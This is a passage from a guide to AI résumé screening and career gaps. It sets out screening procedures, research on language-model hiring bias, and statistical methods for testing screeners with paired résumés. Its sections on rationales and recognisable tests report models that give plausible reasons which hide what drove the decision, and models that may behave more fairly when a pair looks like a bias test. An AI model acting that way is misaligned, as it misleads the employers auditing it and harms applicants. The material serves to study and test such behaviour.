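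Weighing gaps also affects decisions most when the employer knows little else about the applicant. A warehouse worker's application may list little more than two job titles and their dates, so a gap could decide the outcome even though it hardly matters for the job.

### Counting gaps only through a job requirement

Under the third approach, the employer has to say why time away would matter for this job. Castleman and colleagues provide a formal version of the underlying idea. They divide everything known about candidates into attributes that are relevant to a job, X⁺, and attributes that are irrelevant. If f(c) is the set of candidate c's attributes, then

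(f(c) ∩ X⁺) ⊃ (f(c′) ∩ X⁺) ⇒ c ≻ c′

A candidate who has every relevant attribute another candidate has, plus at least one more, should rank higher. Two candidates with the same relevant attributes should tie, so a career gap should affect their ranking only if it affects an attribute in X⁺.

The approach depends on the list of requirements, so each one needs a reason connected with the work. An employer could bring back the gap penalty by requiring "five years' continuous employment". A 12-year minimum would exclude Marsh for being three months short, though three more months would hardly make her a better manager.

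### Four candidates

The approaches give different results for Marsh and three other invented candidates, who have all been out of work for the past 30 months.

| Candidate | Gap hidden | Gap as weak evidence | Gap counts only through a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh, applying to be a payroll manager | The model sees only her payroll experience | A small deduction, though her present job already shows recent practice | No effect |
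| Surgeon | Looks the same as a surgeon who operated last week | Loses a few points, which good references could offset | Must have a current licence and recent operating experience, or retrain under supervision |
| Programmer | The model can't tell which skills are recent | A small deduction, which a coding test should largely replace | Counts only if the job needs recent use of a tool, and unpaid projects can meet that need |
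| Warehouse worker | Loses nothing relevant | May decide the outcome, because the application contains little else | No effect if any certificate the job requires is valid |

Surgery is the clearest case against both hiding gaps and weighing them. Patients' safety depends on a surgeon's recent practice, and charm or a famous medical school can't make up for a lack of it. But, as with pilots, a gap is a poor measure of practice. A surgeon who has spent 30 months managing a hospital department without operating has no résumé gap, but needs the same retraining as one who spent that time out of work.

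The programmer is the best example for treating a gap as weak evidence, because an employer may be unable to list everything that has changed in the field in 30 months. But a short work test would measure directly whether the programmer has kept up, and would also catch employed programmers who haven't.

Judging candidates against the listed requirements is therefore the best default. It ignores whatever a gap predicts beyond those requirements, but the research on job performance suggests that the loss is slight. Hiding dates also helps for jobs such as the warehouse worker's, where no requirement depends on them.

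### A procedure for the screener

The following steps put this into practice.

1. List the job's requirements before opening any application, and decide what would count as evidence for each. If the job needs recent practice, state how recent and why.
2. Find the lines in the application that bear on each requirement, and quote them.
3. Record each requirement as met, not met or unknown. If the application doesn't mention a skill, the entry is "unknown".
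4. Work out the dates of any gap, preferably with ordinary code. Leave the reason blank unless the applicant gives one.
5. Ask whether the gap changes the entry for any requirement. If it doesn't, keep it out of the score and the summary.
6. Apply the same questions to candidates without gaps.
7. If an unknown could change the decision, ask the candidate about it or refer the case to a person.

A screener should not guess the reason for a career gap, because such guesses are usually wrong. If it assumed parental leave, the reason women gave most often in LinkedIn's survey, it would be wrong about nearly four women in five. Guessing illness or pregnancy could also bring a protected trait into the decision unnecessarily.

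The sixth step prevents a screener from investigating only people with gaps. If the screener checks whether Marsh knows the current payroll rules, it should check the same for an applicant who has worked without a break but moved from payroll to recruitment three years ago. That applicant's knowledge is more likely to be out of date than Marsh's.

Models don't always refer the right cases. Castleman and colleagues gave nine models pairs of résumés that differed in one to three of the qualifications listed in the job description, and let them decline to choose. When the résumés differed in one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in about 90% of pairs and GPT-4o mini in about 55%. With three differences, the figures were 99% and about 92%. For most models, over 90% of the errors came from declining to choose when one candidate was better. But when two candidates were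 equally qualified and the résumés signalled race or sex, most models still picked one in more than 10% of cases.

Castleman and colleagues argue that models should lean towards abstaining when the stakes are high, because wrongly rejecting someone does more harm than asking a recruiter to look again. But the recruiter may penalize gaps more than the model does, and referral could also make people with gaps wait longer and answer more questions. The model should therefore refer a candidate when the résumé leaves it unclear whether they meet a requirement, and never because of the gap itself.

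Questions for the candidate should also be about the work rather than the gap. An employer hiring for a payroll job can learn what it needs by asking "Have you run a payroll under this year's rules?" Asking "What were you doing between 2022 and 2024?" may lead someone to disclose an illness and still leave the employer unsure whether they can do the job.

### Freelancers, contractors, career changers and foreign histories

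The procedure also works for people whose careers aren't a series of permanent jobs. A line such as "Freelance payroll adviser, 2022–2024" shows that someone was working but not how much. If the job being filled needs regular practice, the screener should ask. It should do the same for an employee whose job title doesn't show much about their daily work.

Someone with six three-month contracts and a month between each has 18 months of work and five short gaps. The screener should add up the relevant work and shouldn't treat the end of each contract as a resignation. If the résumé doesn't show whether the jobs were temporary, the reason for leaving is unknown.

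When a candidate is changing careers, the screener has to compare tasks instead of job titles. A teacher who has spent 30 months learning to program has no professional programming experience, but finished projects may show that she can use the required programming language. Her teaching experience could also meet a requirement to explain technical matters to customers. Changing careers is not evidence that she is indecisive.

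A screener can misread basic facts in a foreign work history. If Marsh wrote the start date of her present job as 01/10/2024, a screener that assumed American dates would read it as 10 January instead of 1 October. That mistake would shorten her apparent gap from 30 months to 21 and add nearly nine months to her apparent experience. Compulsory military service or a wait for a work permit can leave a gap, but the screener shouldn't assume either. An unfamiliar employer or university is not a sign of low quality. A foreign nursing licence is evidence of training, but the screener can't tell whether the applicant may practise locally unless the application mentions it.

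### Two rationales for the same résumé

Suppose the payroll manager's job requires five years in payroll, experience supervising payroll staff, knowledge of current payroll rules and experience with a particular software package. Marsh's résumé doesn't mention the package. A poor rationale might read as follows, with letters marking the faulty inferences.

> Marsh has a solid background in payroll, but she stepped away from her career for two and a half years, which raises doubts about her commitment (a). Payroll rules change often, so her knowledge is probably out of date (b). She may need to take time off again for family reasons (c). She has no experience with our software (d). A candidate with an unbroken record would be a safer choice (e). Score: 58 out of 100.

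| Inference | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| (a) Doubtful commitment | Caring for a parent is not evidence of how committed she is to payroll, and commitment is not among the requirements |
| (b) Outdated knowledge | It ignores the two years she has spent in payroll since the break |
| (c) Another absence | It predicts her future from her father's stroke, and nobody asks the same of applicants without a gap |
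| (d) No software experience | It treats a missing detail as a missing skill |
| (e) Safer choice | It counts the gap again without connecting it to any requirement |

Each sentence sounds reasonable, and the dates are accurate. A better rationale for the same résumé would be:

> She meets the requirement of five years in payroll, having worked in it from September 2012 to March 2022 and again since October 2024. She probably meets the requirement for supervising payroll staff, because she has been a payroll supervisor at two firms, but the résumé doesn't describe her teams. Based on her present job, she meets the requirement to know current payroll rules, subject to the test that all candidates take. I don't know whether she has used the software package. Her break from April 2022 to September 2024 does not change any of these assessments. I recommend asking her about the software and her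 supervisory duties before deciding whether to interview her.

The better rationale doesn't guarantee Marsh an interview. If the software is essential and she has never used it, the employer can reject her for a reason that would apply equally to someone with no break. A recruiter can also check each entry in the rationale against the résumé, which is impossible with a score of 58.

### How well removing dates works

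Removing dates is the simplest way to hide gaps, and listing the number of years in each job helped applicants in the British trial. That trial measured employers' replies, so it doesn't show how a language model would respond to the format.

*Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) examines a recruitment system whose matching stage does not evaluate time or continuity of employment. The paper finds no way for an irregular career to lower a candidate's match, although the recruiter or the client might still penalize the candidate for it later. It reaches this conclusion by tracing how information moves through the system and does not measure who got interviews.

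Other details may still reveal to a model what the builder tried to remove. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared anonymized résumés for 98 jobs. The résumés were identical except for the languages listed, and none of the job descriptions required a language. How often candidates beat a neutral version still differed between language groups, by 0.8 percentage points for one model and 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. Marsh's graduation year and total experience could likewise reveal her break.

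Removing dates also removes evidence of recent practice, which the surgeon's employer needs. A builder can avoid this by having ordinary code check the dates and give the model only the answer to a stated requirement, such as "has worked in payroll in the past 12 months: yes". The code should prepare every application the same way, because Chen and Xiao's results suggest that a change of format could itself change the scores.

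Builders may underestimate how many fields they can do without. Fath and colleagues asked 798 people with hiring experience to choose what information about applicants a recruiter should see. Participants let through irrelevant and potentially biasing items 32% of the time when they ticked what to exclude, but only 22% when they ticked what to include. They also let through names and photographs (37%) much more often than race and sex (17%), probably because the risk of bias was less obvious. Employment dates were not on the list, but they look at least as harmless as a name. A builder would do better to start with no fields and add one only when a requirement needs it.

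### How well structured rubrics work

A rubric is a written list of criteria that the model scores one at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, argues that a single overall score gives no clear reason for the result and is easily swayed by irrelevant cues. Separate, verifiable criteria make both problems easier to spot.

The wording of each criterion can affect how the model treats a gap. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a rubric for an undergraduate research programme that had about 1,200 eligible applicants. An earlier version used phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm", but the current one describes the behaviour that earns each score, so the model has something definite to look for. For a payroll job, "has closed a monthly payroll without help" is a better criterion than "strong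 career commitment", which would invite the model to penalise a gap.

Separate criteria don't always produce better scores. According to *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), models agreed best with human graders on a set of essays that needed only one overall score, and scoring six qualities at once was harder. The sets contained different essays, which may explain some of the difference, but the result is still a reason to keep a rubric short.

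A careful rubric can also measure the wrong thing. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) describes a screener for new graduates in Japan, where firms often hire for potential and ask applicants to answer open questions. Employers usually keep their standards secret, so the screener's criteria come from careers advice. Answers score better if they begin with a conclusion, focus on a single strength and contain no typing errors. Those criteria may suit that setting, but they wouldn't show whether Marsh can run a payroll.

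A rubric does not make a model consistent either. Chen and Xiao's models all scored candidates against job-specific rubrics, but their comparisons still changed with the presentation. A rubric is most useful for keeping the gap out of the written criteria and showing a recruiter which entry to check.

### How well instructions against bias work

Prompt instructions are the easiest remedy to apply but the least dependable. A prompt based on disability justice reduced GPT-4's bias against disabled applicants, but an equal-opportunity statement did little to reduce bias against applicants for construction jobs who had taken maternity leave.

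In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four instructions against racial and sex bias, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of principles. In simple prompts, the instructions reduced bias almost to zero. They then added ordinary details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumés, despite the instructions.

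Asking the models to reason before answering removed this difference, but it returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tests its instructions on a short prompt therefore can't assume they will work in the full system. The experiment didn't test résumé gaps. Model developers give gaps much less attention than race or sex, so instructions about gaps may be no more reliable.

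Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's internal calculations. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared average activations for texts about two groups, such as Black and White people, to find the direction, u, in which they differed. They also found the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b. While the model screened résumés, they replaced each activation, v, with

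v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. The edit puts every applicant at the midpoint, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. It kept bias below 2.5 points in the open models tested and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

The method requires access to the model's internals, which employers that rent a commercial model usually don't have. A similar edit for gaps might help the warehouse worker, but it could also remove information that a surgeon's employer needs.

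### What developers' guidelines say

Companies that develop language models publish guidelines for their models' behaviour, and some of the principles apply to résumé gaps. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the reasons for the company's guidelines, says that fairness depends on people being able to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to question that treatment. A screener that gives only a score fails that standard, and would come much closer to meeting it by listing the job's requirements and the relevant evidence.

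In its summary of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that its models should be objective by default and should clarify assumptions and uncertain details. This supports recording a missing skill as unknown and leaving the reason for a gap blank. But developers and users can override most of the Spec's guidelines within limits that OpenAI sets, so the defaults may not protect applicants if an employer tells the model to penalize gaps.

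A University of Oxford commentary on Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists equal treatment among the constitution's ethical standards. It also says Claude should try to help users unless Anthropic has instructed it otherwise or Claude considers the request unethical or unsafe. Claude would therefore have to judge whether a rule against all gaps is unethical or merely strict. These principles don't settle how much a gap should count, so the screener's builder has to specify that.

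### Why a fair rationale may not explain the score

A rationale is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the decision. A model can produce a fair-sounding rationale that isn't faithful, because it can write plausible reasons for almost any score.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) introduce a way to find influences that models leave out of their reasoning. They make two versions of an application that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's name, and collect the cases where the decision changes. The factor counts as an unstated bias if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model mentions it in no more than 30% of those cases.

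Researchers tested seven models on 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Factors the models didn't mention shifted interview rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Five of the models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black people. In two versions of a loan application, Claude Sonnet 4 described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one and as acceptable in the other. The versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, which the model never cited as a reason.

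Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in a model trained to reason at length. They examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, compared bias in five models' reasoning with bias in their answers, across 11 kinds of bias. The correlation was below 0.6 in most cases, so in those cases bias in the reasoning would explain less than 36% of the variation in the bias of the answers.

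These experiments mainly concern traits that a model may have learned not to mention. A gap is different because many recruiters consider it a respectable reason to reject someone. A model might therefore cite Marsh's gap when something else, such as her age or sex, lowered her score.

Written reasons are still useful. Having the model reason before it decides reduced bias in some of Karvonen and Marks's tests, and a recruiter can check whether the stated facts are true. For example, Castleman and colleagues found models justifying a choice by "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting. But a rationale can be accurate and omit what lowered the score, so the employer still needs to rescore Marsh's résumé without the break.

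## Testing a screener with pairs of résumés

An employer can test how a screener treats gaps by giving it two résumés that differ only in the gap and comparing its decisions. This works better on software than on people. Kristal and colleagues sent each employer only one version of an application, so they could not tell whether the same recruiter would have treated another version differently. A screener can evaluate both versions, and if each request starts afresh, neither résumé affects the decision on the other.

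The tester should first check whether dates reach the part of the system that produces the score. The matching stage in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* ignores dates, so a gap test of that stage would find no effect even if a later stage penalized gaps heavily.

### Span, experience and gap

For anyone whose jobs don't overlap, three quantities are tied together:

career span = experience + gap

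A career's span runs from the start of the first job to the present. Adding a gap therefore means either removing experience or starting the career earlier, which makes the candidate look older. These versions of Helen Marsh's résumé show both options, with lengths in months.

| Version | First employer | Present job | Span | Experience | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh's own résumé | September 2012 to March 2022 | From October 2024 | 171 | 141 | 30 |
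| No gap, same span | September 2012 to September 2024 | From October 2024 | 171 | 171 | 0 |
| No gap, same experience | March 2015 to September 2024 | From October 2024 | 141 | 141 | 0 |
| Same gap, different reason | September 2012 to March 2022 | From October 2024 | 171 | 141 | 30 |

The same-span comparison includes the effect of Marsh's lost experience, while the same-experience comparison excludes it but makes her look two and a half years older than the candidate without a gap. The education dates in the same-experience version must also move, or a new gap will appear between school and the first job.

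The British trial held experience constant. In Nicks and colleagues' example, the last job ran from "January 2013 to January 2017" on the CV with a gap and from "July 2015 to Present" on the one without. The applicant with the gap had therefore started work two and a half years earlier.

Tests for age discrimination face the same problem in reverse. In *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, Neumark, Burn and Button warn that giving older and younger applicants similar experience may bias a study towards finding discrimination. An older applicant with a young person's experience seems to have years missing, and employers may be reacting to that gap rather than to age.

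A little algebra shows how far the two comparisons can go. Suppose a screener adds *a* points for each month of experience, *b* for each month of span and *c* for each month of gap. Marsh's score then differs from the other two by

same span: 30 × (c − a)

same experience: 30 × (c + b)

If *a* is 0.05, *b* is −0.01 and *c* is −0.02, she scores 2.1 points below the same-span version and 0.9 below the same-experience version, while the gap itself lowers her score by 0.6. As long as the screener rewards experience and doesn't favour older candidates, both comparisons overstate the gap's own effect, so the smaller difference is an upper limit on it. In a model like this, no other choice of dates can isolate *c*, because the gap is always the span minus the experience, so the tester should report both comparisons.

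Another version fills the 30 months with an unrelated job, such as shop work. Its career span and payroll experience match Marsh's exactly, so the comparison shows whether being out of work lowers her score more than working outside payroll would. However, the shop work itself may also affect the score.

The last row of the table keeps every date and changes only the line about her father, for example to "Redundancy and job search" or "Recovery from illness". The reason given for a gap can reveal other facts about the applicant. In the British trial, "Left to become a full-time mother" would have disclosed that the applicant had children, so the researchers mentioned a parent-teacher association on every version of the CV.

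### Following the consequences of a break

Whether a test that adds a gap to a résumé should also reduce the candidate's work experience depends on the question the test is meant to answer. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that makes such choices explicit. Its CV-screening part includes a diagram of which attributes affect which others. In the diagram, a candidate's sex affects the hiring label only indirectly, through attributes such as education and work experience.

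To make a pair, they change one attribute, work out its consequences from the diagram, and have GPT-4o write the new personal statement. The fictional author's background and the structure of the text stay the same. If x is the original text, x′ the altered one and f the output of the screening model, the effect on that candidate is

f(x′) − f(x)

The CV part has about 1,000 such pairs. When GPT-4o itself rated the candidates, the total shift in the probabilities it gave to labels such as "weak" and "outstanding" averaged 0.21 for a change of sex, 0.36 for age and 0.42 for race. The effects built into the diagram were larger, at 0.37 for sex, 0.91 for age and 0.64 for race, but the researchers chose those values, so they don't show what a fair screener should do.

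A tester could add a career break to such a diagram. Letting the break reduce experience gives the same-span comparison, which an employer needs if it wants to know what returners lose in total. Blocking that path gives the same-experience comparison, which comes closer to showing whether the screener penalizes the gap itself.

### Writing the base résumés

Real résumés are the best starting point. For each of their eight roles, Nicks and colleagues took the most common skills and experience from 12 real CVs and had human-resources professionals check the result.

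The candidates should be borderline, because a gap can't change the decision on someone the screener would accept or reject anyway. The résumé-writing prompt in *Small Changes, Big Impact* specifies three weaknesses: too little experience, a missing secondary skill and a recent job in a different industry. The missing skill is the safest of these for a gap test. If a candidate's experience is close to a stated minimum, the same-span comparison may mostly measure the effect of that minimum.

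Code should calculate the dates from the day of the test. In the British trial, 249 applications showed a gap one month too long because nobody had moved the end date forward when a new month began.

Code should also confirm that nothing else changed. Chen and Xiao used an automatic check that each rewritten résumé kept the required facts and added no unsupported skills, and 505 of 510 passed. People should read a sample as well. When Castleman and colleagues reviewed 80 pairs by hand, they removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the summary at the top.

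### What to vary and what to record

| Factor | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Length | 3, 6, 12, 30 and 60 months |
| Recency | Still going on, ended a year ago, ended five years ago |
| Reason | Care, illness, redundancy, study, prison |
| Explanation | None, a line on the résumé, a sentence in the cover letter |
| Sex implied by the name | Female, male |
| Occupation | Ten, including at least one that requires recent practice |

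This table allows 3,300 combinations, because the stated reason can vary only when a gap is explained. Few employers could test them all properly, so it is better to choose one main comparison in advance and then change one factor at a time. An unexplained gap is a sensible main case, since most people with gaps don't mention them on the application.

To find out whether a gap hurts women more than men, the tester has to compare the effect in the women's half of the sample with the effect in the men's half. Detecting a difference of a given size between the halves takes about four times as many pairs as detecting an average effect of that size.

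The tester should record four outcomes.

- **Score.** This reveals small penalties best. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 8 points, about 130 pairs are enough to detect an average penalty of 2 points.
- **Rank.** Each version should go into the same pool of other applicants, in separate runs. The tester then notes how far the candidate moves and whether they drop out of the group a recruiter would read.
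- **Advance or reject.** This matters most to the applicant, and it depends on the employer's cut-off.
- **Summary.** The tester counts how often the summary mentions the gap and how often it also gives the reason.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures changes in rank by "exclusion", the share of the top *n* résumés that fall out of the top *n* after a change. Four retrieval models, which rank résumés by similarity to a job advertisement, dropped 46% of their top five on average when the researchers changed only the race or sex implied by the name.

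Seshadri and colleagues measured how positive the summaries were, along with their reading ease, reading time and subjectivity, among other things, after checking with human-resources staff that such measures reflected readers' preferences. Measures of tone could miss a gap penalty because a phrase like "with a two-and-a-half-year employment gap" is neutral, so it is safer to count how often summaries mention the gap.

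### Noise, order and prompts

A language model can give different answers when it screens the same résumé twice. Suppose 20% of candidates are so close to the cut-off that each run is a coin toss, and the rest always get the same answer. Two runs on identical résumés will disagree for 10% of candidates, half in each direction. If a gap test on these candidates shows a flip rate of 15%, most of those flips could be noise.

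The tester should run every résumé at least five times without changing it to measure how often the decision flips at random, and report that rate beside the flip rate for gaps. Random flips tend to cancel out in the net difference, which is the share of candidates who lose by having a gap minus the share who gain. Five runs of 100 pairs still contain only 100 candidates, so they shouldn't be counted as 500 pairs. The tester can average the runs for each candidate and then compare the averages.

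A gap test needs a trivial edit as a baseline, such as writing "09/2012" for "September 2012", because repeating a run doesn't show whether a screener overreacts to such edits. Seshadri and colleagues tested for this by replacing ten characters in a résumé with their neighbours on the keyboard, and by replacing line breaks with spaces. These edits sometimes moved the rankings about as much as changing the name to imply a different race or sex.

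Even the best model in Chen and Xiao's study, which was right in 78% of pairs, reversed 29.6% of matched decisions when only the presentation changed. A reversal can correct a mistake as well as introduce one. A simple keyword-matching program reversed only 4% of its decisions but preferred the stronger candidate just 49% of the time, so stability alone isn't enough. The program was stable partly because the test kept many of the key phrases in every version.

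How the prompt is passed to the model also affects its accuracy. With a plain text prompt, the Llama model that scored 78% was right in only 62% of pairs and reversed 36% of its decisions. The test should therefore use the employer's exact model, settings and instructions. Repeating the test with a few rewordings of the instructions will show whether the result depends on a particular phrase. Castleman and colleagues tried three variations of their prompts and found similar results.

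If the screener compares several candidates at once, their order may affect the outcome. Chen and Xiao avoided this by scoring each résumé separately, while Castleman and colleagues randomized the order. An employer whose screener works in batches should test it in batches, placing Marsh's résumé near the top of some and near the bottom of others. The two versions of her résumé should never be in the same batch, because they would compete with each other.

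### How many pairs

Each pair has one of four results: the screener advances both versions, rejects both, advances only the version without a gap, or advances only the version with one. The usual test for such data, McNemar's test, ignores the pairs in which the decision stayed the same. If B candidates go from advance to reject when the gap is added and C go the other way, the statistic is

χ² = (B − C)² / (B + C)

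A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 47 candidates lose and 23 gain, χ² is 8.2, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

The number of pairs to plan for depends on D, the share of pairs expected to flip, and d, the net difference. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for a statistics program, gives a formula that for 80% power at the 5% level comes to approximately

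n = [(1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)) / d]²

Power is the chance that the test will detect a difference of the expected size. Suppose adding a gap changes the decision from advance to reject in 10% of pairs and from reject to advance in 5%. Then D, the share of pairs with different decisions, is 0.15, and d, the net difference, is 0.05, so the tester needs about 470 pairs.

| Advance to reject | Reject to advance | Net loss | Pairs needed |
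|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 5 points | 220 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 470 |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1,100 |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 3,530 |

The net loss is the same in the top three rows, but testing a noisier screener takes up to five times as many pairs. Pairing still takes much less work than giving the two versions to separate groups of candidates. If about half the candidates advanced, detecting a 5-point loss that way would take roughly 1,560 résumés in each group.

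Software offers several versions of McNemar's test, and the choice can change the conclusion. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) give a medical example in which 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The standard test gives a p-value of 0.033, while the exact version gives 0.053. They advise against the exact version and the one with a continuity correction because both miss too many real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. It gives 0.035 in this example, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded the 5% target in the 9,595 scenarios they examined.

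These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Fifty résumés written from one payroll template are not independent, because a quirk in the template affects all fifty. To account for this, Chen and Xiao repeatedly resampled whole occupations instead of single pairs, and treated the resulting ranges as exploratory because they had only 17 occupations. Adding new templates therefore helps more than adding résumés written from the same ones.

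### Showing equal treatment

A vendor may report that its screener showed "no significant difference" between candidates with and without gaps, but the test may have been too small to detect one. Suppose adding a gap changes the screener's decision from advance to reject for 10% of candidates and from reject to advance for 5%. A test with 100 pairs has only about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference.

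The Behavioural Insights Team urges similar caution about the non-significant effect of a gap in the British trial.

To show equal treatment, the tester needs an equivalence test. This begins with a margin, the largest net difference the employer is willing to treat as negligible. The tester then calculates a 90% interval for the net difference, where n is the number of pairs:

(B − C)/n ± 1.645 × √(B + C − (B − C)²/n) / n

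If the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin on both sides, the test supports equivalence at the 5% level. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

Suppose the margin is 3 points. In a test of 100 pairs, a gap hurts 6 candidates and helps 4. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the interval runs from a gain of 3.2 points to a loss of 7.2, so the test doesn't show equal treatment. In a test of 1,000 pairs, a gap hurts 52 candidates and helps 48. The interval now runs from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 2.0, which is inside the margin.

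If the screener treats the two groups alike but by chance gives the two résumés different results in 10% of pairs, a test with an 80% chance of passing needs about 340 pairs with a 5-point margin, 950 with a 3-point margin and 2,140 with a 2-point margin. The employer should write down the margin beforehand, because a tester might be tempted to widen it after seeing the data.

The employer has to choose the margin, the largest loss it will accept for people with gaps, because statistics can't supply it. If 20,000 people with gaps apply each year, a loss of 3 percentage points means 600 more rejections, and the employer has to say why that is tolerable. A screener that stays within the margin could still have an unlawful adverse impact on a protected group, such as women or disabled people, because the margin only limits the loss for people with gaps as a whole.

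A very large test can produce the opposite confusion. With 10,000 pairs, a net loss of 1 point can be both statistically significant and well inside the margin, so the report should give the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

### The opposite check

A screener that gave every applicant the same score would pass any gap test, so the tester also needs pairs in which one candidate is better qualified, to check that the screener gives that candidate the higher score.

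Castleman and colleagues have a good method for building the pairs. For each of 186 job advertisements, they started from a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications, then removed some of those qualifications to make a weaker candidate or added preferred ones to make a stronger one. Their measure, criterion validity, is the share of pairs in which the model picks the stronger candidate.

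When the résumés differed in one qualification, GPT-5 picked the stronger candidate in about 87% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in about 47%. Llama scored low mainly because it often declined to choose. Declining is the right answer when candidates are equally qualified, and Llama did so 96% of the time with equally qualified software engineers. A test that used only equal pairs would therefore have rated it among the best.

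For a gap test, the opposite check should include at least three kinds of pair:

- a nurse with a valid licence and the same nurse with a lapsed one
- a payroll manager who has used the required software and one who has not
- a surgeon who has operated in the past year and one who last operated 30 months ago

None of the candidates in the licence and software pairs should have a gap, so the screener can't use one as a shortcut. The surgeon's résumé should have two versions, one with a gap and one showing the 30 months spent in hospital management. A screener that scores down only the version with the gap is responding to employment dates, not to the lack of recent practice.

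If the screener gets all 100 of 100 such pairs right, its true error rate is probably below 3%. Most employers should demand an error rate close to that when checking for a licence, since a licence is either valid or not.

### Realistic résumés and recognizable tests

Tests on invented résumés tend to make screeners look better than they are. When Castleman and colleagues repeated their test on anonymized real résumés from a Reddit forum, criterion validity fell by 9 points on average. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 72% to 43% on software jobs. Results also depend on which model wrote the résumés. When the candidates differed by two qualifications, GPT-4o mini picked the stronger one in 90% of the pairs written by Gemini but only 74% of those written by Claude.

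An employer can reduce this problem by using at least two models to write the résumés and by adding past applications, used with permission and with names removed. Real histories often contain overlapping jobs, which the tester must merge before calculating experience. The tester should also leave out some combinations, such as a 22-year-old with a five-year gap between two professional jobs.

To check that the altered résumés look realistic, the tester could show recruiters 100 résumés, half of them altered, and ask which are which. If the recruiters get 60 or more right, the alterations are probably visible.

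A screener trained to avoid discrimination may also be more careful than usual when it sees two nearly identical résumés in one conversation, because the pair looks like a bias test. Toker and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a Llama model responded less to race, sex and age than models trained on the benchmark's own data, and they suspect that the developers' later training is the reason. That training may not cover résumé gaps, so a model's fair treatment of race and sex is weak evidence that it treats gaps fairly.

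A paired test should hide its subject, unlike the opinion statements that Guey and colleagues used. The tester should submit each version of the résumé in a separate request, among ordinary applications, with the usual company details and no mention of fairness. The tester can then repeat part of the test with both versions side by side. If the penalty for the gap is clearly smaller in the side-by-side test, the model is probably responding to signs of a test, and the results from the separate requests are the better guide. Searching the model's written reasoning for words such as "test" may also help, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test.

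Another risk is that the model's training data included a published set of test résumés. Castleman and colleagues build their résumés from current job advertisements, so a tester can produce new pairs whenever the model changes.

### A sample result

Suppose an employer tests its screener on 1,000 base résumés in ten occupations. Each résumé has a 30-month gap that ended two years ago, explained as care for a parent. The employer sets a margin of 3 points in advance and chooses the same-experience comparison as the main one. The invented results follow, with intervals in points and minus signs for gains.

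| Change to the résumé | Advance to reject | Reject to advance | Net loss | 90% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a second run) | 31 | 29 | 0.2 | −1.1 to 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Gap added, same span | 92 | 38 | 5.4 | 3.5 to 7.3 | below 0.001 |
| Gap added, same experience | 54 | 36 | 1.8 | 0.2 to 3.4 | 0.06 |
| Reason changed from care to redundancy | 33 | 29 | 0.4 | −0.9 to 1.7 | 0.61 |
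| Reason changed from care to illness | 70 | 34 | 3.6 | 1.9 to 5.3 | below 0.001 |

The second run gives a flip rate of 6%, so most of the 9% in the main comparison could be noise. The net loss of 1.8 points isn't statistically significant, but its confidence interval extends past the 3-point margin, so the employer can't claim equal treatment either. If the true loss is 1.8 points, the employer would need about 3,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that it is within the margin.

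In the same-span comparison, candidates with a break lose 5.4 points in total, and 3.6 of those disappear when experience is equal. Most of the loss therefore comes from the credit the screener gives for longer experience. Capping that credit at what the job requires would probably help more than instructing the screener to ignore gaps.

The screener treats care and redundancy alike within the margin, but it penalizes illness. With only four comparisons, a p-value this small is very unlikely to be a false alarm. The dates and experience are identical in both versions, so the screener must be responding to the mention of illness. This penalty could amount to disability discrimination, so the employer should stop passing stated reasons to the scoring model and repeat the test.

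The gap appears in 64% of the screener's summaries and the reason for it in 22%. If every summary that gives the reason also mentions the gap, a recruiter who reads only the summaries will see an unexplained gap for 42% of these candidates, although all of them explained it.

In the opposite check, the screener ranks the nurse with the valid licence higher in all 100 pairs, but it ranks the payroll manager with the required software higher in only 71. The employer shouldn't use it to reject payroll applicants until that result improves, even if the gap penalty is small.

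## Checking a screener once it is in use

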